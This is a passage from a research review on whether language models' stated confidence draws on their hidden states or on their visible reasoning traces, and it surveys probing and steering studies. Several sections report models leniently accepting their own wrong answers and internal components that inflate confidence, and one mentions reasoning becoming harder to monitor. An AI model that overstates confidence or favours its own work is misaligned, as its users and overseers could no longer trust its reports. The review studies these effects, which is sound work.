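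On the first set of questions, the probe beat DeBERTa in same-question comparisons that used all the available pairs, so these results don't rule out some private information. But the probe chose the right answer in only 53% of pairs on school maths problems, and in 57% on another version of Ouro. Neither result was clearly better than chance.

A fairer comparison would combine the two approaches by having a second model of similar ability process the same question and trace, then training identical probes on both models' hidden states. If the probe on the original model still did better on new traces for the same questions, neither question difficulty nor a weak text reader would easily explain the difference.

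### Whether stated confidence uses the information

A model can have useful information in its hidden states without reporting it. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the activations of six chat models as they produced the first token of an answer. On TriviaQA, the best classifier predicted whether Llama-2-7B's answer was right with 77.6% accuracy. Asking the model for its confidence after it had answered gave 63.4% accuracy, barely above the 62.1% from always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama-3-8B, however, asking worked about as well as the classifier (78.9% against 78.2%).

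Comparing a probe with a model's stated confidence favours the probe, because it learned from thousands of graded answers while the model received only a prompt. When the probe does better, it shows that the stated confidence doesn't reflect all the information in the model. The model may have used a different part of that information, or used the same signal as the probe and converted it badly into a number. Agreement between the two doesn't prove that the model used the signal the probe detects, since both might depend on the difficulty of the question.

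Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to make the model more accurate and concluded that their error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Removing the signal's direction from the hidden states while the model wrote changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Asking the model to try again when the probe detected an error did not help. Replacing the 3B model's hidden states with those from a correct trace reduced its accuracy from 65% to 35%, and using an equal blend of the original and replacement states reduced it to zero.

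The last experiment is hard to interpret because the blended states made the output incoherent, and disrupting the whole computation cannot show what one signal within it does. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction from the 7B model's states raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, but on too few problems to mean much.

More importantly, all these experiments measured whether the model solved the problem, not how confident it said it was. A signal of likely failure might lower the model's stated confidence even if it doesn't help the model correct its answer. Testing this requires changing the signal while keeping the text fixed, then measuring the confidence the model reports.

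## Interventions on the internal states that carry confidence

To learn whether a model uses the information that probes find in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states and see whether the stated confidence changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google, and repeated part of the work in a reasoning model. They wanted to know whether a model forms its confidence only when a user asks for a rating, or forms it automatically as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later.

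Gemma first answered trivia questions without a reasoning trace. The researchers then showed it each question with the answer it had given, followed by instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes. They focused on the line break right after the answer, where Gemma has processed the question and answer but not the request for a rating. Any confidence it stores there must have formed before it read the request.

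### Steering, patching, swapping and blocking in Gemma

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states. Kumaran and colleagues computed theirs by averaging Gemma's states over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average over 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector should represent confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Steering at the line break worked best at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the colon that ends the prompt, where Gemma produces its rating, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. Confidence therefore seems to appear first at the line break and reach the colon later.

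Patching tests whether a single state holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the tokens of answers that Gemma had rated highly with an average over other answers. This removed the information about the answer, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original state at one position and one layer. Restoring the state at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Deletion is the opposite test. It replaces one state with an average over high- and low-confidence answers and leaves everything else intact. Deleting the state at the line break partly disrupted Gemma's ratings.

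To test whether the line break only holds a copy of the answer, from which the model works out its confidence later, the researchers swapped states between questions. In 400 high-confidence answers, they replaced the line-break states with those from low-confidence answers to other questions of similar length. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Inserting high-confidence states into low-confidence cases raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so disruption from a foreign state cannot explain them.

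The swap is good evidence that the stored state carries confidence from one question to another, but it does not show whether the state describes the answer or the difficulty of the question. Gemma's low-confidence answers probably came mostly from hard questions, and a state that meant "this question is obscure" would also lower the rating when moved to another question.

Blocking helps somewhat with this. It sets the attention between two positions to zero, so information can't pass directly from one to the other. For this test, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, and counted how often the digit changed.

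| Connection blocked | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon to token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |

Gemma gathers information from the answer at the line break, then retrieves it at the final colon. Blocking the colon from attending directly to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma does not compute its confidence from scratch when asked.

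In the longer prompt with ten classes, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no more effect than the control, perhaps because information also passed through the hundred or so instruction tokens in between. Hiding the whole answer from every later token changed 70% of ratings, compared with 40% when only the line break could attend to the answer. Much of the information therefore passes through the line break, but 40% is still well above the control. Some of the assessment may take place in the instruction tokens, after the request for a rating.

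### What the stored state contains

The hidden state at the line break helps predict Gemma's stated confidence beyond what the probabilities of the answer's tokens can predict. Kumaran and colleagues summarized those probabilities in six ways, including their mean, their minimum and the probability of the first token. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and adding the hidden state explained a further 38%. For comparison, when Gemma rated the same answers in two different prompts, one set of ratings explained about 40% of the variation in the other.

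Interventions at the token just before the answer support the same conclusion. Gemma selects the first word of its answer there, but steering, patching and deletion at that token all left its stated confidence unchanged. So Gemma does not simply report how easily it produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues think it evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as in a second-order model of confidence.

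Their comparison rules out a readout of token probabilities, but it doesn't show what makes up the 38%. Any feature that correlates with confidence could contribute, including the question's topic and how familiar a name looks. Privileged access would depend on how much of the 38% another model could have predicted from the same question and answer, which they did not test.

### The replication in Magistral

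Magistral Small is an open reasoning model from Mistral AI with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. Kumaran and colleagues gave it about 5,000 trivia questions and let it reason for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. They then gave it back the whole response, including the reasoning trace, and asked it to choose a confidence class without further reasoning. Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time. Because low ratings were rare, the researchers kept every answer rated 0.7 or below and drew their test cases from the two extremes.

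Patching worked much as it had in Gemma. Because the evidence for an answer was now spread along the reasoning trace, the researchers replaced the states across the question, trace and answer with averages. Restoring only the state at the line break after the response recovered much of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token did not. A single vector can therefore carry a usable summary of a long reasoning trace. Swapping states also worked, but high-confidence states raised low ratings more than low-confidence states lowered high ones. The researchers attribute this difference to ratings crowding at the top of the scale.

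Deletion gave a different result. Deleting the state at the line break disrupted Magistral's ratings no more than deleting the token after it. Deleting the state at the final colon did disrupt them, so the method worked in this model.

Probes suggest why patching succeeds and deletion fails. The researchers tried to predict the rating from hidden states at regular intervals along the trace. The predictions improved as the trace went on and were best at its last token, where they were about as good as at the line break. If the same information is available in several places, deleting one copy does little harm, and patching in one good copy is enough.

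This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no attention-blocking results for Magistral, which would test it directly. Deleting the line break and blocking the final colon from attending to the trace would show whether the model falls back on the trace. The line break can supply Magistral's confidence, but nobody has shown that the model normally gets it from there. It could also reread the trace when asked. The paper's conclusion that reasoning models retrieve a stored confidence rather than compute it on request is therefore better supported for Gemma than for Magistral.

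The peak at the end of the trace is also less surprising than it sounds. Kumaran and colleagues print an example about the name for a hare's nest, in which the trace ends by stating the answer, "form". By the last token of that trace, the model has processed the whole argument and the conclusion, nearly everything it will have at the line break.

### A stored confidence can come from reading the text

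In the swap experiments, changing a model's internal states changed its stated confidence even though the text stayed the same. This contradicts a simple version of the trace-reading account, which predicts no effect, but it doesn't show that confidence is independent of the trace. A model can only use text by computing hidden states from it. If the trace contains "I'm not 100% sure", those states must represent the doubt before it can affect the stated confidence. Overwriting that representation will change the number, even though the doubt came from the words.

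The interventions therefore show where Gemma stores its confidence and roughly when that confidence forms. They don't show whether a competent outside reader could have reached the same confidence from the same text. In Magistral, the stored information might be a running summary of visible checks and doubts, or it might include something no outside reader could work out, such as how close the model came to naming a different animal's home. Both kinds of information would build up along the trace, so a buildup doesn't distinguish them.

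In the Gemma study, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the answers for words such as "maybe" and "probably". It found none, so their steering vector could not simply represent hedging. The same can't be assumed of Magistral, whose traces are long enough to contain many such words. A probe that predicts confidence from the end of such a trace may partly be detecting how tentative the wording was.

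Kumaran and colleagues say that their results are consistent with some degree of introspective awareness, citing the concept-injection experiments, but they leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense. That seems right, since a model that forms an assessment unprompted, keeps it and later reports it has some of what people mean by introspection, whether or not an outsider could match the assessment.

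### Detecting errors with the same stored state

If the stored state is a real assessment of the answer, it should help with tasks other than rating confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

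Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence did (0.74), and a probe on the line-break state did much better (0.96), even though Gemma had not yet seen the instruction to check the answer. These figures measure how well each signal predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the verdict was right. The probe's high score means that the verdict was largely settled by the line break.

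A harder test used the 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 which changes would produce a correct answer, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.52. The probe reached 0.77 in Qwen2.5-7B. The hidden states thus contain some information, though only a little in Gemma, about whether the model can find the right answer, and the model's stated confidence does not reflect it.

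Patching and deletion again gave different results. Hiding the answer almost abolished Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line-break state then recovered 74% of the lost ability. But deleting that state in an otherwise normal run had no effect. Deleting the state at the answer's last token did serious damage in the early and middle layers, and at some layers deleting both states did even more. The extra damage suggests that both positions carry the signal. The last token's state can make up for the loss of the line-break state, but the reverse is only partly true, since the last token also carries part of the answer.

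Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on this signal in the middle of a trace, and that it causes their backtracking. They did not test this, because neither of their models wrote a trace.

### Confidence that guides behaviour without being accurate

Internal confidence can also affect whether a model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They steered it with a vector for high or low confidence just before it chose. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

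That breakdown is less informative than it looks. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in probability of the best real option minus the change in probability of abstaining. Since Gemma always picked the most probable option, this quantity comes close to determining whether it abstained. The steering vector has a similar problem. They built it from cases in which the model strongly or weakly preferred answering to abstaining, so we would expect it to affect abstention.

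In all four models tested, including GPT-4o, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for the probability of the chosen option. Stated confidence was worse than that probability at predicting which answers were right, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects something that also affects its decisions but is not simply a better estimate of whether its answer is right.

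Gemma's hidden states just before the answer predicted its stated confidence fairly well, explaining 39% of the variation, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After accounting for both measures of confidence, the researchers found no additional correctness signal that helped predict abstention. They conclude that internal confidence drives the decision to abstain, and that the model has no privileged access to whether its answer is correct. For a user, the signal's accuracy matters more than its location, because confidence read directly from an inaccurate internal signal is also inaccurate.

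### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found internal components that raise confidence ratings regardless of the evidence. They studied two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions without a chain of thought and then stated a confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In some cases, this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers, and they used those cases to trace which parts of the network had produced that preference.

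Most of the preference for high numbers came from a small set of components in the middle and later layers, acting at the last token before the rating. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets. Cutting the 3,000 strongest of more than half a million connections removed 74–79% of this preference.

Weakening these components made the models much better calibrated. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, steering reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama, replacing the components' output with an average cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Moderate steering left a higher ECE (0.063) than replacement but a better Brier score (0.146 versus 0.161, where lower is better). Replacement probably also removed some of the variation in confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones.

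To find out what the components respond to, Zhao and colleagues tried other substitutions in Qwen. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". They replaced this with "politician" (the correct answer), "political leader", "priest" (another wrong answer) or "board game". All four kinds of substitution lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components express confidence in whatever the model has said, whether or not it is true.

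The selection of cases limits that conclusion, because the researchers kept only wrong answers for which inserting the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised it, and when they repeated the search on those, the ten most important components were all different. These models may therefore have a second mechanism that responds to correctness. Still, the study gives reason not to treat every internal cause of stated confidence as self-knowledge, since some of that confidence may come from a default setting that no trace would reveal and that is unrelated to the particular answer.

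### How answers draw on the trace

The trace-reading account also requires a model to use its trace after it has finished reasoning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured attention from the final answer back to the trace in three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The final answers to school maths problems were short written solutions, and as the models wrote correct ones, their attention moved forward through the trace and kept returning to a few important steps, such as the plan and the conclusion. Human annotators found this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and in 3 of 26 wrong ones.

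These models attend to the trace while they answer, and their attention is more orderly when the answer is correct. Part of this pattern probably arises because a written solution repeats the steps of the trace in roughly the same order. In wrong solutions, a muddled trace could cause both the scattered attention and the error.

Chen and colleagues interpret the orderly pattern as a sign of internal certainty. When they steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B towards it, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.1% and the average probability of the most likely token rose from 82.8% to 84.1%. This supports the first step of trace-reading, that later tokens draw on the trace. But Chen and colleagues did not ask the models for a confidence rating, so the study doesn't show which parts of the trace a model draws on when it writes one.

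### A confidence direction that controls backtracking

The experiments so far start from a finished text, whereas according to the mediated account, internal uncertainty causes the model to write doubts into the text in the first place. The best test of this is in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues. They used three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and the R1-Distill model used in many of the studies above.

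They began with what they call answer proposals, sentences in which the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. Most rechecking therefore left the answer unchanged, and if it had any effect, it was on the model's confidence.

After each proposal, the researchers inserted a sentence asking for confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the hidden states over 100 high-confidence cases and over 100 low-confidence cases, and used the difference as a confidence direction. They made a second direction, the commitment direction, from the difference between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones, after which it continued. They then added or subtracted each direction for a single token and measured the model's stated confidence and the probability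 that it would continue with a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But".

| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability: subtracted / added | Stated confidence, 0–9: subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
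| R1-Distill | Confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill | Commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

Although the researchers had fitted the confidence direction only to the models' ratings, it controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did. But subtracting the commitment direction lowered stated confidence by at most 0.6 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.2 points for the confidence direction. The two directions differed less in how much they raised confidence, partly because many ratings were already near 9.

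This asymmetry suggests that the confidence direction isn't just another way of making the model stop, since it should then have been interchangeable with the commitment direction. The two were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers where the confidence direction worked best (1 would mean identical directions). The commitment direction seems to act close to the output. In Olmo, its positive end corresponds to the marker that closes the trace, whereas the confidence direction corresponds to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other.

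The effect also lasted beyond the next word. Cheng and colleagues kept steering from a proposal in the middle of the trace onward. On average, adding confidence led to 4.2 fewer later proposals and about 1,300 fewer tokens, while subtracting it led to 4.8 more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens. Adding confidence weakly from the start shortened traces by 8–20% and slightly reduced accuracy, mostly on hard problems. Olmo's score on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it skipped some necessary checks.

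The intervention also changed the model's wording. On one competition problem, Olmo normally wrote that it thought the answer was 107 because it couldn't find anything better, and then considered whether the answer might be smaller. With confidence added to its internal state, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and ended its reasoning. An outside reader would rate the second version as more confident. The problem and the reasoning up to that point were identical, so the difference in the text came entirely from the change to the internal state.

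### The trace as both effect and evidence

These results support the first half of the mediated account, that internal confidence affects what the model writes in its trace. They also suggest that the trace affects internal confidence. When internal confidence is low, the model is more likely to start a recheck, which becomes part of the text it uses to compute its confidence at the next step. A failed check lowers its confidence and leads to more checking, while a successful one raises its confidence and makes it more likely to stop.

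Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of the text by adding a confident statement of the answer where the model had proposed one and would normally have rechecked it. In all three models, this ended the reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering a single token did. A neutral sentence with the same answer had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the effect came from repeating the answer and part from the confident wording. Steering was better at preventing an immediate "Wait". Both the text and the internal state therefore affect whether the model keeps reasoning.

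If models keep checking until they are confident, most finished traces will end in high confidence. This might help explain why Magistral called 92% of its answers "Almost certain", though a habit of overstating confidence would have the same result. Checking until confident would also explain why models that set their own reasoning length write more when they are less sure.

It is less certain how strongly the loop operates without steering. Stated confidence correlates only weakly with stopping, with rank correlations of 0.15 overall and 0.22 within a trace. Because models stop at only one of many proposals, the highest possible values were about 0.59 and 0.57, but the correlations are weak even compared with those. Models also sometimes stop without being confident. Cheng and colleagues describe traces in which the model resigns itself to an answer because it has already spent so long.

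The hidden states correlated with stopping more strongly than stated confidence did. On a separate test set, the correlation for the hidden state's position along the confidence direction was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. When the final answer was wrong, stated confidence was almost unrelated to stopping, while the hidden-state correlations were still 0.36 and 0.58. These two models apparently act on an internal assessment that their stated confidence only partly reflects.

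In R1-Distill, the corresponding correlation was zero, although its hidden states predicted how likely a backtracking word was, as in the other models. Cheng and colleagues point out that Olmo and Qwen3 had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, whereas R1-Distill learned by imitating traces. R1-Distill may have picked up rechecking partly as a style, which would fit the evidence that reasoning-tuned models hedge more without being less certain. It is also the model whose confidence changed when researchers removed doubts from its trace. The best evidence that a model reads its trace therefore comes from a different model than the best evidence that internal confidence governs when the trace ends.

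The second half of the mediated account, that the final number comes from the trace, is less certain. Adding the confidence direction at the request for a rating changed the number while the text stayed fixed. But the researchers had fitted the direction at that same point, where the model may already have finished reading its trace, so this result does not show that confidence reaches the number by a route that bypasses the trace. They report no ratings from an unsteered model that read the steered traces. If Olmo's more decisive text about 107 raised an unsteered copy's confidence as much as steering raised the original's, the text alone could explain the effect. A smaller rise would suggest that some of the internal signal reached the number without passing through the text.

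## How to design an experiment that separates the explanations

The results of each kind of study so far fit at least two explanations, usually because the text and the hidden states change together. An experiment that separates the explanations needs two models that rate each other's traces, outside readers with the same knowledge as the writer, steering that changes the internal states independently of the text, and a condition in which the model writes no reasoning. Researchers have tried parts of this design, mostly on final answers or written solutions, but nobody appears to have combined them to study a reasoning model's confidence.

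### Crossing writers with readers

Models A and B answer the same questions, each with a reasoning trace. Each model then rates every trace, its own and the other's, in a fresh conversation. The prompt is always the same and doesn't say which model wrote the trace. A loses little information in a fresh conversation, because it computes almost the same hidden states when it processes its own trace again. The table gives the AUROC of the ratings in two hypothetical cases.

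| Reader | Case 1: A's traces | Case 1: B's traces | Case 2: A's traces | Case 2: B's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In case 1, A beats B by 0.04 on A's traces. Anyone who tested only those traces might credit A with private access. But A also beats B by 0.04 on B's traces, so A is simply the better reader. In case 2, A leads by 0.04 on A's traces and B leads by 0.04 on B's, so each has an advantage on its own work. The average advantage is

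½ [(A on A's − B on A's) + (B on B's − A on B's)],

which is 0 in case 1 and 0.04 in case 2. Each reader and each set of traces enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so differences in reading skill and in how easy the traces are to judge cancel out.

With 200 traces per model, half of them correct, a difference of 0.04 can easily arise by chance. The standard error of the own-work advantage is then about 0.03 if the four scores vary independently. It falls to about 0.014 with 1,000 traces per model.

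The experiment should score confidence against both correctness and whether A later commits to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that reasoning models' stated confidence tracks later commitment much more closely than correctness. B might spot A's errors as well as A does and still be worse at predicting when A will abandon its answer.

### False advantages and hidden ones

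A model's familiarity with its own style could produce the pattern in case 2 without private access. A may treat its own "wait" as a habit, while B takes it as a sign of doubt. B could learn this about A from examples, so both readers should see the same few hundred traces from each writer, marked right or wrong, before they rate new ones.

Differences in training data are harder to control for. If A learned about Athens from a book that B never saw, A can check a claim in its trace that B can't. A sibling of A, trained on the same data from different starting weights, would make a good third reader. If the sibling rates A's traces as well as A does, shared knowledge probably explains A's advantage over B, although a close sibling might also reproduce part of A's internal signal. Shared data can also hide an advantage. If B learned to reason by imitating A's traces, it may rate them about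 as well as A does.

Models are also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a fully crossed design in which six open vision-language models each judged all six models' answers to questions about medical images, with the source of each answer hidden. They collected 122,364 verdicts on wrong answers. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it.

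In a second experiment, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Jin and colleagues found that the models favoured their own right answers as well, but by less. On average, they accepted their own right answers about 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong ones. For a yes-or-no verdict,

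AUROC = ½ (1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted),

so this bias lowers AUROC on a model's own work by about 0.035. That would almost cancel the advantage in case 2. The bias varied a lot between models, however, and the judges saw answers rather than reasoning traces.

A regression can separate plain favouritism from a real advantage. Let "own" be 1 when the reader wrote the trace and "correct" be 1 when the answer is right:

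rating = reader + writer + s × own + correct × (reader's skill + writer's clarity + g × own).

The term s includes any favouritism that raises all of a model's ratings of its own work equally. The own-work advantage, g, is the extra gap between ratings of right and wrong answers that appears only when a model reads its own trace. In the medical experiment, the corresponding difference was about −7 points.

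Parts of the crossed design have been tried on reasoning models too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the steps of their own and each other's solutions to open-ended maths problems. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, but it was also worst at catching errors in its own solutions, so the higher acceptance rate seems to reflect leniency more than insight. All three models found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest of them at the task, so a comparison of readers that ignores who wrote the text can mislead.

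Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models. When the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models judged their own solutions to choose among them, accuracy barely improved. It improved most when they judged solutions from other model families. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while solving, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's.

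If they are right, the errors left in a trace are the ones its writer's own checks missed, whereas an outside reader has not already overlooked them. The regression cannot remove the writer's disadvantage, because that disadvantage lowers g itself. A clearly positive g would therefore be good evidence that the writer contributes something of its own, but a g near zero would be weaker evidence that it doesn't.

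### Matched readers and disputed questions

Crossing cancels differences in general skill, but A and B may still know different subjects, so they should be about equally accurate on each topic in the test. The comparison should also include more than one kind of outside reader, because a weak reader makes any model seem to have privileged access to its own internal states.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, sets a useful standard by requiring a model's report about its own computation to be more accurate than the best of three observers that see only the visible text. These are another copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on such texts. Ferrara ran only the copy, which was a fair comparison because the original model's internal states had been altered and the copy's had not. With ordinary confidence ratings, a copy can't serve as an outside observer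 because it has the same weights and so the same access. The model's ratings should therefore be compared with those of the stronger model and the trained classifier.

The most informative questions are those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On these questions, a reader gains nothing from knowing which questions are hard for both models, or from favoring answers it agrees with. Suppose A gives a high rating to any answer it would have given and a low rating to every other answer. All of A's own traces then get the same high rating, whether they are right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. To do better, A has to be less confident on the questions it got wrong.

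Researchers can then test whether adding A's rating to the best outside reader's prediction improves it more than adding a second outside reader's rating does. Ideally, each model writes several traces per question, so the same test can compare right and wrong answers to one question.

### Keeping or re-encoding altered states

An own-work advantage would not show how A arrives at its rating. Researchers can find that out only by creating internal states that the text does not determine. The procedure below is a proposal, but most of its steps have precedents.

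1. A writes a trace while the researchers steer its hidden states towards low confidence.
2. They stop steering at the end of the trace, before the answer. Models can store a confidence right after the answer, and steering there would overwrite the rating directly.
3. With the altered states still saved, they add the answer and ask A to rate it.
4. They give the same text to a fresh copy of A without steering and ask for the same rating.

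The baseline is A's rating after an unsteered trace that reaches the same answer. In an invented example, average confidence is 80% at baseline, 60% with the altered states kept, and 66% after re-encoding. Steering therefore lowered confidence by 20 points. An unsteered copy that re-encodes the trace still gives a rating 14 points below baseline, so that part of the drop came from the text, which expressed more doubt because of the steering. The other 6 points disappear when the copy recomputes the states, so they came from the altered internal states.

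The part that disappears may not show that A bypasses its own trace, because steering may have changed how A represents a word such as "probably" and so made A misread the trace. Also, the saved and recomputed states agree without steering, so the test shows what can affect the rating, not what normally does. Keeping the steering within the range that A's states cover across ordinary traces would make the result more relevant to normal use.

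The closest test so far is *Latent Introspection*, in which a model could detect an earlier injection only through its saved states. But the study was about concepts rather than confidence, and it used a chat model with no reasoning trace.

The result also depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain question, steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The large rise came after the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. A confidence test might therefore find nothing only because of how its prompt was written. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also cautions that the effects of steering can persist in saved states without the model recognizing them.

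### Controls for the steering test

Steering can change a model's answer without giving the model any information about itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected concepts into small models and compared their answers to a question about the injection with their answers to an unrelated factual question whose correct answer was no. The probability of "yes" rose just as much on the factual question. In a confidence test, steering might similarly push a model towards low numbers whatever it is rating.

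A should therefore also rate an unrelated answer from earlier in the same conversation, and that rating should not change. The unrelated answer should be one that A is unsure about, because an easy control could miss a general shift that appears only when the model is uncertain. In *Latent Introspection*, steering shifted answers to easy factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points but answers to questions about common misconceptions by up to 25.8, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection.

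Random vectors are another control. Ferrara points out that a random vector usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful vector of the same length, which makes it too weak a control. He recommends matching the vectors by how much they change the model's output rather than by length.

The same study offers a reason to ask models for a numerical confidence rating. Eight open models could not report whether someone had altered their computation. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 after a real alteration and 0.86 after a sham one (AUROC 0.647). The ratings therefore contained information that the yes-or-no answers did not, though they may have reflected only that the computation had been disturbed.

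One of the eight was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill. Between 79% and 88% of its responses were unusable, partly because its reasoning could run past the 512-token limit, and only 12 complete comparisons remained. The steering experiment by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues would be a better starting point, with an unsteered copy of the model added to rate the steered traces.

### Why a false label does not test access

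An experiment can't remove a model's access to its own internal states simply by telling it that another model wrote its trace, because the same weights still process the same trace. The model can still get the same information from the trace, so any change in its confidence rating comes from the label.

Telling a model who wrote a text can change how it responds to the text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another model. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against their answer, and they changed the answer 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when told that they had produced the argument themselves. The crossed design should therefore hide the author everywhere, or vary the stated author independently of the real one. If a model's advantage on its own work appears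 under both labels, the label does not explain it.

### Answers without visible reasoning

In the fourth part, A answers without writing any reasoning, then states its confidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to better pretraining and some changes in architecture, so researchers should be able to run this part on harder questions as models improve. The model must write no reasoning at all, because a commercial model that hides its trace from users may still have the trace in its context when it states its confidence.

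The question-only account predicts that removing the trace leaves confidence unchanged. On the trace-reading and mediated accounts, A can then judge only from the question and its answer, so a matched reader given both should do as well as A. The direct-access account predicts that A still does better than that reader.

Removing the trace also removes the computation used to write it, so A might do badly because it never formed a useful signal. A probe on its hidden states can test whether the signal is there. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a well-calibrated confidence signal in a forecasting model's hidden states before reasoning began, but the model's stated probability did not reflect that signal. If A shows the same pattern, A has the information but does not report it, which counts against direct access in that model.

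### Results that would refute each account

| Account | Results that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Question-only | A gives its right answers higher ratings than its wrong answers to the same question, or a more doubtful trace lowers the rating of an unchanged answer |
| Trace-reading | A beats the best matched readers with and without a trace, and altered states change its rating of the same text when the control ratings stay put |
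| Direct-access | Matched readers do as well as A with and without a trace, and the whole steering effect survives re-encoding even though a probe still finds the altered signal in the saved states |
| Mediated | Steering internal confidence never changes how an unsteered copy rates the resulting trace, or A meets the conditions that refute trace-reading |

The trace-reading row requires both results because each could have another explanation. A's lead over the readers could come from special knowledge, and the steering effect might occur only in states that never arise naturally.

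To refute direct access, researchers have to show that an advantage is absent, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that. Ferrara used an equivalence test on 11,216 pairs of trials and found that any ability to detect alterations was smaller than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. For confidence, researchers might decide in advance that an own-work advantage below 0.02 is too small to matter. Under the earlier assumptions, ruling out anything larger would take at least 1,300 traces per model, even if the measured advantage were zero.

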